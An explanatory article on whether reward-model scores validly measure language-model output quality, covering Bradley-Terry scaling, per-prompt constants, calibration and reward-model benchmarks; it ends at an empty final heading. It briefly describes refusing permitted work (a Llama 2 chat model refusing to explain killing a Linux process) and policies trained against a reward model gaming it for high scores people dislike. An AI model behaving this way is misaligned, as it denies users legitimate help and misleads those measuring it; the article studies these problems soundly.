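# Reward-model scores as a measure of the quality of fine-tuned language models' outputs

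## What a reward score is and how studies use it

A reward model is a language model trained to grade answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward score, which is higher for answers that people are likely to prefer. Developers build reward models mainly to train chatbots and other assistants, but researchers also use them to measure the quality of a model's writing. They have a newly trained model answer a few hundred prompts, score every answer with the reward model, and report the average as the measure of quality. Whether a higher average means better writing depends on how the reward model was built and how the tested model was trained.

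A language model is first trained to predict text. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which a model with only this training is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated web text, whereas a model with further training names him, adds his dates in office and stops. The further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The next step is to collect preference comparisons, in which an annotator reads two or more completions (answers sampled from a model) to the same prompt and marks which is better. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expertly written answers.

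*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole sequence for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for the supervised stage, which used about 13,000 prompts. For the comparisons, they ranked four to nine completions for each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The team then fitted a reward model to the pairs using the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one completion to the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, answered prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy towards higher scores. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its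 starting point, kept the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, makes the preferred completion more probable relative to the rejected one, and adjusts most where the policy has the pair in the wrong order. The trained policy is also an implicit reward model. Its reward for a completion is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that completion to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because DPO produces no separate reward model, researchers who want ordinary reward scores for a DPO model have to train or borrow one.

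### Three jobs of a reward model

In reinforcement learning, the reward model supplies the training signal. Best-of-N sampling uses it to select the highest-scoring of N completions to a prompt. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, plots this highest score for N from 1 to 100. The third use is measurement, where the scores are used only to describe the model, without changing it.

These jobs make different demands, so a reward model can do one well and another badly. A reward model used to select completions only has to rank those for the same prompt, so its scores for a poem need not be comparable with its scores for a tax question. One used for training has to keep giving sensible scores as the policy changes in response to them. One used for evaluation has to rank whole models by their average scores over many prompts, and its errors must not favour one of the models. Gehrmann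 (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and the evaluation metrics of fields such as machine translation perform the same task, and that each field should borrow the other's methods. But he holds that neither can replace the other, citing Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure).

### The usual evaluation

A researcher first holds out some prompts from training. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses 200 such prompts for each configuration, and *Llama 2* uses 584 for helpfulness and 1,586 for safety.

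Each model then answers every prompt. A language model draws its words at random from a distribution, so its answers depend on the sampling settings. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution, and top-p cuts off the least probable words. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) samples its evaluation completions at a temperature of 0.6 for one model and 0.7 for another, with top-p at 0.9 for both. It sets both values to 1 when the completions need to reflect the starting policy's own distribution. A reported score therefore depends on the settings as well as the model, and a score at a temperature of 0.6 measures a sharpened version of the policy.

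The reward model scores each completion, and the researcher averages. With *n* prompts and *k* completions to each, the mean reward is

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x_i, y_{ij}),$$

where $r(x_i, y_{ij})$ is the score of the *j*-th completion to prompt $x_i$. The comparison between models rests on this mean or on a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer gets the higher score. The two can disagree, as in this invented example with one completion per prompt:

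| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why leaves turn red | 1.0 | 1.4 | B |
| Summarise a news article | 0.2 | 0.5 | B |
| Write a short poem about rain | 3.6 | 1.1 | A |
| Mean | 1.6 | 1.0 | A |

Model A has the higher mean score because of a single poem, although model B scores higher on two of the three prompts. Win rates can also be calculated in more than one way. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* estimates the win rate from the difference between the two means, Δ, and the variances of the two sets of scores, as $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2})$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the scores in the table, this formula gives model A a win rate of about 63 per cent, even though A loses on most prompts. The formula assumes normally distributed scores and ignores which answers belong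 to the same prompt. Three prompts are far too few for it, but a few extreme scores can have the same effect in a larger sample.

### What "quality" names

Psychologists use the word construct for something they want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies their central requirement to language models, which is that a measurement has construct validity if it accurately reflects the construct it is meant to measure. Reliability is a separate property, consistency, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) distinguishes three forms of it. Scores should be similar on separate occasions, they should be similar for equivalent wordings, and several indicators of one construct should agree.

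A reward model is almost automatically consistent across separate occasions, since it gives the same text the same score up to small numerical differences. This is little evidence of other forms of reliability. In *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a post on his blog Interconnects, Lambert uses a publicly available reward model to score a sentence as words are added. "I love to walk" scores −0.385 and "I love to walk the dog" scores 2.305, but adding a comma and the word "what" lowers the score to −0.201. The example uses fragments rather than answers, and only one reward model from the early years of the field, but it shows that a perfectly repeatable score can change sharply between similar texts for no evident reason.

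Low reliability also limits how much validity researchers can demonstrate. They usually test a measure's validity by comparing it with an outside criterion, which for reward scores is normally human ratings. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), for example, correlates reward scores with the average human rating of the same answers. By a standard result in psychometrics, a measure with a reliability of 0.40 cannot be expected to correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, with an outside criterion, even one measured without error.

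Human ratings contain considerable error, though. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. In *Llama 2*, raters' agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on a statistic that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. Agreement was lower when the two models had similar win rates, which is when researchers most need a dependable criterion.

Agreement with people is not quite enough either. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026), which covers the use of language models to code social-science texts, requires that a valid code arise from the construct rather than from its surface correlates. Much the same applies to reward models. A reward model that only counted words would agree with annotators whenever the longer answer was better, and would fail everywhere else. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists further requirements, including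 that a measurement cover all relevant aspects of the construct. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) recommends that researchers define the construct precisely and then test validity in several ways.

"Quality" is poorly defined because it could mean correctness, helpfulness, literary merit, or whatever annotators prefer, and a reward model directly learns only the last of these. Ouyang and colleagues wanted answers that were helpful, honest and harmless, but they acknowledge that their annotators were not the users who wrote the prompts. They also told annotators to prioritize helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a different weighting from the one used in that evaluation.

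The InstructGPT annotations cover literary merit less well. Besides giving each output an overall rating from 1 to 7, annotators answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, on matters such as invented facts, violent content and harmful advice. None concerned style or originality, although 45.6 per cent of the prompts asked for some kind of generated text, including stories. Good prose may well have raised the overall ratings, but the size of any effect is unknown. Gehrmann adds that preferences also cover matters such as when a model should refuse a request, which depend on the policies of the organisation that builds it. He therefore considers such reward models hard to transfer and hard to compare with one another.

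### Why the practice spread

Human evaluation is slow and expensive. The main helpfulness comparison in *Llama 2* used about 4,000 prompts with three raters each, too many to repeat for every variant a team trains. The Meta team therefore looked first at reward scores when choosing among variants, "to save costs and increase iteration speed", and kept human evaluation for the major versions. A reward model also gives the same output the same score each time and, unlike a language model prompted to act as a judge, needs no grading instructions.

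Ouyang and colleagues used reward scores in the same way during development. They chose their supervised models by reward score on validation prompts and used it to judge an in-house contest for the best GPT-3 prompt. They had reason to trust reward score over validation loss. The loss began to worsen after one pass through the data, but further passes improved both the reward score and the human ratings, so relying on the loss would have led them to stop training too early.

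Both projects used the reward score to screen candidates and relied on human judgments for the final evaluation. The Meta team also checked the scores against ratings from three annotators on a 7-point scale and found them well calibrated overall. It tracked a second reward model, trained on public data, and saw no divergence between the two. Because its own reward model might favour its own models, it also had GPT-4 compare them with ChatGPT. Their lead shrank, but the latest model still won more than 60 per cent of the time. A study that reports mean reward as its result without such checks uses the automated scoring but omits the human evaluation and other checks that justified its use.

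### The objective mismatch argument

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, give the general form of the worry. Training from human feedback has three parts, they argue, each with its own numerical goal. Reward-model training aims at agreement with recorded comparisons, policy training aims at a high reward score, and evaluation aims at some notion of a useful assistant. Researchers tend to assume that success at one carries over to the others. Lambert and Calandra call the gap an objective mismatch, and they trace it through each link:

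- Between reward model and policy, engineers look for stable training runs in which the reward keeps rising. The reward model that makes this easy need not be the one whose scores best track usefulness.
- Between reward model and evaluation, the reward model learns from a closed set of comparisons that does not match the eventual users. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons often tops out at 60 to 75 per cent.
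- Between policy and evaluation, they think the contribution to the mismatch is smallest but the symptoms are easiest to see, because one can plot the reward during training against an outside evaluation and look for the point where the curves part.

DPO merges the reward model and the policy, which removes the first of these interfaces. It does not narrow the choice of preference data or evaluation.

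*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper whose evidence consists of examples, such as a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. It establishes that the correlation between reward and usefulness needs proof, but not that the correlation is absent. Later work suggests that some of the correlations involved can hold. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that reward models' results on their test correlate highly with performance in later use. But the argument applies most strongly to the practice at issue here. If the reward model that trained the policy also evaluates it, there is no independent measure to compare with the reward, so the results cannot show a mismatch.

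### The inference and its assumptions

The claim to test is that model A's answers have a higher mean reward than model B's, and that model A therefore gives better answers. This inference requires at least five assumptions.

1. The scores lie on a comparable scale, so that a gain of half a point on one prompt can fairly offset a loss of half a point on another. In a standard reward model only differences between scores matter, and Ouyang and colleagues could shift theirs until the demonstrations averaged 0.
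2. The scores agree with people's judgements on the kind of prompt in the test. Agreement on the ranking of whole models (system-level) is a different thing from agreement on individual answers (segment-level), and Gehrmann notes that the two do not always go together.
3. The scores are indifferent to features that have nothing to do with the quality in question. Length and a confident tone are among the suspects in Gehrmann's survey.
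4. The agreement survives optimisation. A policy that has trained against a reward model may produce answers on which the score is high and human opinion is low.
5. Equally good answers get equal scores even when they are very different from one another, which is doubtful if, as *Artificial Hivemind* observes, nobody trains reward models to recognise that a prompt can have several good answers.

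## What the Bradley-Terry fit fixes and what it leaves open

How the Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into scores determines whether scores on different prompts share a scale. A comparison records which answer someone preferred but not how good either was, so the fit fixes only some properties of the scores.

### The model and its loss

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952 as a way to analyse paired comparisons, and it can rank players from the results of their games. In the form Lambert gives, every item *i* has a positive strength $p_i$, and the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ leaves an expression that depends only on $r_i - r_j$. For two completions to one prompt it becomes

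$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here *x* is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the completions, $r(x,y)$ is the reward score, and the symbol ≻ stands for "preferred to". The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

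$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)\big],$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred completion, $y^-$ the rejected one, and 𝔼 the average over the dataset. A pair with equal scores contributes 0.69 to the loss. If the preferred completion scores 3 points higher, the pair contributes only 0.05, and if it scores 3 points lower, 3.05. Training therefore adjusts the scores most where a pair is in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

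*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one way to derive this formula. It assumes that each completion has a fixed true value, that annotators perceive this value with some error and pick whichever completion seems better, and that the difference between the errors on the two completions follows a standard logistic distribution. The size of the annotators' errors therefore sets the scale of the scores, so more consistent annotators would produce larger score gaps between the same completions.

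They also point out that each completion has little data. A public arena that ranked 130 language models had over 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, a completion typically appears in only one comparison. Its score must therefore be based mostly on features it shares with other completions, so the gap between two scores is a prediction rather than a count of votes.

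The formula also means that how often people prefer answer *a* to *b*, and *b* to *c*, determines how often they should prefer *a* to *c*. Suppose the first two figures are 90 per cent and 60 per cent. Bradley-Terry scores that match both imply a third figure of 93 per cent. If the real figure is 70 per cent, no set of scores fits all three, and the best compromise depends on which pairs are most common in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution of the sampled completions. Two teams could therefore collect judgements from the same people, sample completions from different language models, and end up with different scores for the same answer.

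### The undetermined constant

Even with perfect data, the fit leaves one thing open. Let $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is any function of the prompt alone. Then

$$r'(x,y_1)-r'(x,y_2)=r(x,y_1)+c(x)-r(x,y_2)-c(x)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The likelihood depends on the scores only through these differences, so it is the same for *r* and *r′*.

This does no harm when two models answer the same prompts. If model A gives the answer $a_i$ to prompt $x_i$ and model B gives $b_i$, the difference between their mean rewards is

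$$\bar r_B-\bar r_A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(x_i,b_i)-r(x_i,a_i)\big],$$

and the constant cancels within each bracket. With several completions per prompt it still cancels, provided that both models supply the same number for each. It stops cancelling if a researcher drops one model's empty or truncated answers and keeps the other model's answers to those prompts.

The per-prompt constants do not cancel in comparisons between different prompt sets. A model that averages 2.1 on coding prompts and 0.8 on poetry prompts may be no better at coding, because the constants for the two kinds of prompt could account for the whole gap. For the same reason, an absolute threshold, such as accepting any answer that scores above 0, may be strict on one prompt and lenient on another. The diversity benchmark NoveltyBench also relies on absolute scores when it converts rewards into grades from 1 to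 10.

Correlations that pool answers from different prompts can change even more. In this invented example, two prompts have two answers each:

| Prompt | Human rating | Reward score | Score with 6 subtracted on prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Correlation with rating | | −0.8 | 1.0 |

The two columns of scores predict the same preferences within each prompt, so the Bradley-Terry loss is the same for both. But the reward model looks badly wrong by one column's correlation and perfect by the other's. The normal-distribution formula for win rates also depends on the constants. If they vary widely between prompts, they inflate the variance of both models' scores and push the estimated win rate towards 50 per cent.

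A trained network has to output a specific number, so it settles on a constant for every prompt. The starting weights and the features that prompts share can both affect this constant, although no comparison tests it directly. These constants need not be noise. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to score human-rated answers to 378 prompts, with four answers to each. For each reward model, they kept the top-scoring 30 per cent of the whole pool and averaged the human ratings of those answers. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, the six selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

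They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt, generated by two small language models. This removes the constant and leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. The average rating nevertheless fell for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33. Three of the six had been trained on pairwise preferences, including the two with the largest falls.

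The overall level of the scores on a prompt therefore carried some information about how good its answers were, even where no comparison had determined that level. The amount varied between reward models, and the researchers' attempts to recalibrate the scores using the generated answers did not clearly improve on the raw scores. Anyone who wants to use an absolute threshold has to test it on the reward model and kind of prompt in question.

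A convention can also fix the constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small penalty on the square of $r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)$, which pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. They needed this to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores. Without the penalty, the minimum might just be the score from whichever reward model had the lowest constant on that prompt. The convention makes the levels more consistent but does not give them an absolute meaning, since the scores for a training pair of two bad answers are also centred near zero.

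### What a point of reward means

Score differences are measured in log-odds. The first answer's score minus the second's is the natural logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first, meaning the probability that they do divided by the probability that they don't. A difference of 0 means an even chance, and differences of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 points correspond to probabilities of about 62, 73, 88 and 98 per cent that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer.

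In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) report the scores that a reward model called FsfairX gave two explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. A well-formatted answer that invented an "autumn hormone" received −3.0312, and a short, correct answer received −3.0468. The gap of 0.0156 corresponds to a predicted preference of only 50.4 per cent for the wrong answer, but a count of which answer scored higher would record a full win for it. A reader also can't tell from a score near −3 alone whether either answer is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise notes that single scores need a further calibration step before they can be read as probabilities of being correct.

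Equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in usefulness either. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compare an answer that people would prefer to a reference answer 99 per cent of the time with one they would prefer 99.9 per cent of the time. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two answers. Yet their rewards differ by 2.3 points, as much as the rewards of answers preferred 50 and 91 per cent of the time, and a mean counts the two gaps equally. Wang and colleagues also doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish such high probabilities.

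Scores from two reward models can differ in scale as well as in their additive constants. The models may have been trained on labels from annotators with different error rates, or one may produce larger gaps than the other for the same preferences. If one model's scores vary by 5 points and the other's by half a point, differences in their plain average come almost entirely from the first model.

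Razin, Wang and colleagues show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that the spread of the scores is independent of their accuracy. Multiplying every score by a positive *c* multiplies the variance by $c^2$ but doesn't change which answer scores higher, and accuracy depends only on that ranking. They therefore put all their reward models on one scale before comparing them. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each reward model so that its lowest score in the dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This method is simple, but two extreme answers set the scale for all the rest. When applied to a whole dataset, none of these rescalings removes an offset that varies from prompt to prompt.

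### Mean reward and win rate

Because the unit is log-odds, a researcher can turn each score difference into a predicted preference and then average the preferences. Like a count of higher scores, this average can disagree with the mean reward. Suppose that model B scores 0.5 below model A on nine prompts and 6 above it on the tenth. B's mean reward is higher by $(9\times(-0.5)+6)/10=0.15$. The predicted win rate is

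$$\frac{9\,\sigma(-0.5)+\sigma(6)}{10}=\frac{9\times 0.378+0.998}{10}\approx 0.44,$$

so people would be expected to prefer B's answer only 44 per cent of the time. A win rate that simply counts higher scores gives B 10 per cent. The table adds the opposite case, in which B is slightly better on nine prompts and much worse on one.

| Summary | B 0.5 lower on nine, 6 higher on one | B 0.5 higher on nine, 6 lower on one |
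|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, B minus A | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Predicted win rate of B | 44% | 56% |
| Prompts on which B scores higher | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The predicted win rate is the right summary for a claim about how often people would prefer one model's answers to another's. It limits the influence of any single prompt, since a lead of 6 points counts almost the same as a lead of 60. But it is accurate only if the score differences are the right size. If the reward model gives a difference of 2 where it should be 1, the predicted win rate on that prompt will be too extreme. Counting the prompts on which each model scores higher avoids this problem, because only the order of the scores has to be correct, but it gives a lead of 0.0156 the same weight as a lead of 6.

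The mean is the right summary when differences matter in proportion to their size and the reward model measures them accurately. In the second column, B's one very bad answer might contain dangerous advice, which a win rate of 56 per cent would conceal. In the first column, the 6-point lead could reflect a real improvement over a useless answer or an error by the reward model, and someone has to read the two answers to find out. Reporting both summaries at least shows when a few prompts are responsible for the result. Eisenstein and colleagues report both the average reward and the share of prompts on which the trained model outscores the model it was trained from.

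### InfAlign's calibration test

The constant shifts all the scores on a prompt together, but the spread of the scores can also differ between prompts. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined this with a reward model trained on a public Anthropic dataset of helpfulness comparisons. For each of 10 randomly chosen test prompts, they sampled 100 completions from the reference policy, the language model from which reinforcement learning starts, and plotted each completion's score against its rank among the 100. If the reward model were perfectly calibrated in their sense, the points would lie on the diagonal. On most prompts the points were far from the diagonal, and how far varied between prompts.

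Balashankar and colleagues define the calibrated reward of a completion as its win rate against the reference policy, meaning the share of that policy's completions that it outscores, with ties counting half. This differs from the usual statistical meaning of "calibrated", under which, for example, people prefer the first answer in 70 per cent of the pairs where the reward model gives that answer a 70 per cent chance of being preferred.

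A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. If the true log-odds on some prompt followed a bell curve, a reward model that reproduced them exactly would fail the InfAlign test, because its scores would cluster in the middle instead of being evenly spaced, as ranks are. A program that ranked answers alphabetically would pass. The test therefore does not measure agreement with people, which the Meta team checked by comparing Llama 2's reward scores with human ratings.

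The test is useful for evaluation because it shows that the spread of scores varies between prompts. Suppose the 100 scores span half a point on one prompt and ten points on another. A gain of half a point could take an answer from worst to best on the first prompt but barely move it on the second. The second prompt therefore has much more influence on the mean reward. This is reasonable if its answers differ more in quality, but misleading if the reward model merely spreads its scores more widely there. The test does not show which is the case, and it covers only ten prompts and one reward model.

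### Putting prompts on a common scale

Standardising is the simplest remedy for uneven spread. For each prompt, the researcher scores a set of completions, subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software-engineering agents, does this to Bradley-Terry scores within each group of attempts at a task, on the grounds that the scores have no shared scale across tasks. It then shrinks the standardised scores that are already close to zero, so that small deviations from the average have little effect.

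Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. With two completions to a prompt, the standardised scores are always 1 and −1, whether the original gap was 0.01 or 5. If a researcher standardises each model's scores using only that model's own completions, every model ends up with a mean of zero. The mean and standard deviation therefore have to come from a set of completions common to all the models being compared.

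Converting scores to win rates against a reference model, as Balashankar and colleagues do, removes the constant and the spread. The converted score lies between 0 and 1 and stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the original scores. Its average over a model's completions is that model's win rate against the reference.

Estimating win rates requires extra sampling. With *K* reference completions to a prompt, the estimated win rates for that prompt are all within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2K)}$ of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 100 completions and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 0.14, and reducing it to 0.05 would take over 700 completions. Averaging over many prompts reduces the error in the overall figure, so an evaluation with many prompts needs fewer completions for each. A more awkward limitation is that any answer that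 beats every reference completion scores 1, however good it is, so win rates against a weak reference cannot distinguish two strong models.

Wang and colleagues instead keep some of the size of the differences. Their transformed score is

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. They derive it by calling an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference, which under the Bradley-Terry model has the probability $\sigma(r-r^{\mathrm{ref}})$. They want training to make each answer more probable in line with its chance of being good. Training with a KL penalty multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor that is exponential in its reward, so the reward that achieves this is the logarithm of that chance. Well below the reference, the transformed score rises almost point for point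 with the original. Well above it, the transformed score levels off.

The reference has to vary with the prompt. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set it at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 samples. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that". Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference made the trained model worse, as expected if a score of zero means something different on each prompt. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, because subtracting a constant for each prompt does not change the best policy. The full transformation gave higher win rates than raw rewards at every distance from the starting model, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model.

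These results support using the transformation as a training target, but using it to report quality needs more care. In the example above, with A's answers as the reference, B's average is 0.18 below A's in the first case and 0.33 below in the second. With B's answers as the reference, B has the higher average in both cases. The formula penalises falling below the reference more than it rewards exceeding it, so a fair comparison needs reference answers from a third model.

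### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that much of this precision is unnecessary, because reward models are usually used to find good answers. For that purpose, the learned reward only has to put any two prompt-answer pairs in the same order as the true reward does, which makes it an increasing function of the true reward. The Bradley-Terry model is fitted to get both the order and the probabilities right, and getting the probabilities right may be harder. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether each answer won or lost its comparison, and using the classifier's output before conversion to a probability as the reward.

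The argument is sound for best-of-N sampling, where Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. In reinforcement learning, the spread of the scores also matters. In their experiment, they treated one reward model as the ground truth and made a second by compressing its scores without changing their order. The second model had perfect accuracy but low variance, and training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models whose scores were more spread out.

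Comparing models by their mean scores also requires more than the correct order of answers. Suppose model A's two answers to a prompt have true rewards of 1 and 1, and model B's have 0 and 1.8. A's mean is 1 and B's is 0.9. Replacing every reward *r* with $e^r$ keeps all the answers in the same order, but A's mean becomes 2.72 and B's becomes 3.52, so the ranking of the models reverses. The order of the answers determines which model has the higher mean only if one model's share of answers above any given score is never smaller than the other's, and is larger for some scores. Otherwise, the result depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, which a reward model trained or tested only for correct ordering may get wrong.

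### Regression-trained and generative reward models

Some reward models learn from ratings of individual answers. Annotators might rate helpfulness from 0 to 4, and training then minimises the squared difference between the model's score and the rating. This determines the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them, so Eisenstein and colleagues note that such models do not have the undetermined constant. The scores can still be wrong, and their meaning depends on what the annotators meant by each rating, but they are at least on a scale defined outside the reward model.

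Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what this extra information contributes. They split the regression loss into one part for errors within a prompt and another for the error in the prompt's average score, and trained otherwise identical networks with and without the second part. At the larger of the two network sizes tested, the networks trained without it had slightly higher pairwise accuracy within prompts, 76.1 per cent against 75.3. But they were worse at comparing answers across prompts, and the answers they selected from the whole pool had ratings 0.12 points lower.

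*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares regression with Bradley-Terry training on the same underlying answers, using ratings for regression and preferences for Bradley-Terry. Regression did much better across the paper's pool of models, although the paper cites earlier work that found little difference at around 70 billion parameters. The preference data left out pairs that annotators could not tell apart, because a Bradley-Terry model trained on binary choices cannot represent a tie. Regression therefore had information about equally good answers that Bradley-Terry lacked.

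Generative reward models write a critique of an answer and then a score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains them with reinforcement learning, which worked only when they started from a model already trained to reason. It also trains Bradley-Terry models, which convert the network's internal representation at the end of the answer into a number. A written score uses whatever scale the instructions set, often whole numbers, so ties are common, and repeated runs can disagree. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prompted two of Anthropic's Claude models as judges and reduced both problems by averaging ten sampled ratings per answer. Subtracting prompt averages made those judges' selections worse too, by 0.098 and 0.215 points.

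## How closely scores agree with human judgement

Only human judgements can show whether a higher reward score goes with a better answer. Researchers test this by having a reward model score answers that people have already compared or rated. The level of agreement depends on whose judgements they use, what kind of text they test, and whether they compare individual answers or rank whole models.

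### How often people agree with one another

Two people who read the same pair of answers often choose differently, so even an ideal reward model cannot match every human choice. InstructGPT's annotators agreed less than three-quarters of the time, and Gehrmann cites an agreement rate of 73 per cent for SEAHORSE, a dataset of over 100,000 human judgements about summaries.

An ideal reward model could match a person's choices somewhat more often than another person would. It would always pick the more popular answer, so it would disagree with a person only when that person was in the minority, whereas two people can disagree because either of them is. Suppose that on every pair of answers a share *q* of people prefer the more popular one. Two people then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. If they agree 73 per cent of the time, *q* is about 0.84, so the ideal reward model would match about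 84 per cent of individual choices.

When two people agree on 73 per cent of pairs, the highest share of human choices that a reward model can match is between 73 and 84 per cent. This ceiling is lower if the disagreement is concentrated in certain pairs. For example, if people are unanimous on 46 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, both their agreement rate and the ceiling are 73 per cent.

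### Benchmarks for reward models

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing would score 50 per cent. RewardBench (Lambert and others, 2024) was the first benchmark of this kind. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has 2,985 prompts with two answers each, covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Some pairs set working code against code with a bug, and some of the safety pairs test whether a reward model favours a refusal only when refusing is right.

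RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, is harder than the original RewardBench. On most of its tasks, the reward model has to score one good answer above three worse ones, so guessing succeeds only 25 per cent of the time. The prompts are also new, which makes it less likely that a reward model has already trained on them. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on both benchmarks for many of the models it covers. In this list, the highest score on the original RewardBench is 95.1, from the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which scores 76.5 on RewardBench 2. The highest score on RewardBench 2 is 77.2, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model prompted to choose the best answer. The list contains only models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

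The drop from 95.1 to 76.5 looks larger than it is because the first figure is a pairwise accuracy and the second is a best-of-four score, which are on different scales. If a reward model ranks the good answer above each of three rivals 91 per cent of the time, and the comparisons are independent, it ranks that answer above all three on about 75 per cent of prompts. The comparisons are not independent, since they share the same good answer, so a slightly lower pairwise accuracy could produce the same score. Neither measure is directly comparable with a human agreement rate.

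Frick and colleagues doubted that benchmarks like the original RewardBench predict how useful a reward model is in training, partly because the worse answer in a pair often contains a deliberate error. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), uses errors that language models made without being told to. One part has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The votes came from 6,120 people and covered 20 language models. The other part uses questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. For each question, one language model wrote 32 answers, and the reward model has to score the correct ones above the incorrect ones.

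Athene-RM-70B was the most accurate reward model on the human votes, at 66.6 per cent excluding ties. A group of language models prompted as judges reached 68.6 per cent. On the questions with checkable answers, Athene-RM-70B's accuracy ranged from 59 per cent in graduate-level science to 79 per cent in mathematics.

Frick and colleagues then used nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected answers to the same 8,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices with DPO, put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, and collected 12,190 votes. The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B scored 1216 on the site's scale, compared with 1178 for the untrained original. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

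Accuracy on the human votes predicted these results better than any other measure in the benchmark, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them. This is fairly weak evidence about training in general, because it comes from nine reward models, one starting model and one training method. But it does show that a high benchmark score may not carry over to another use.

### Evidence from ratings and votes

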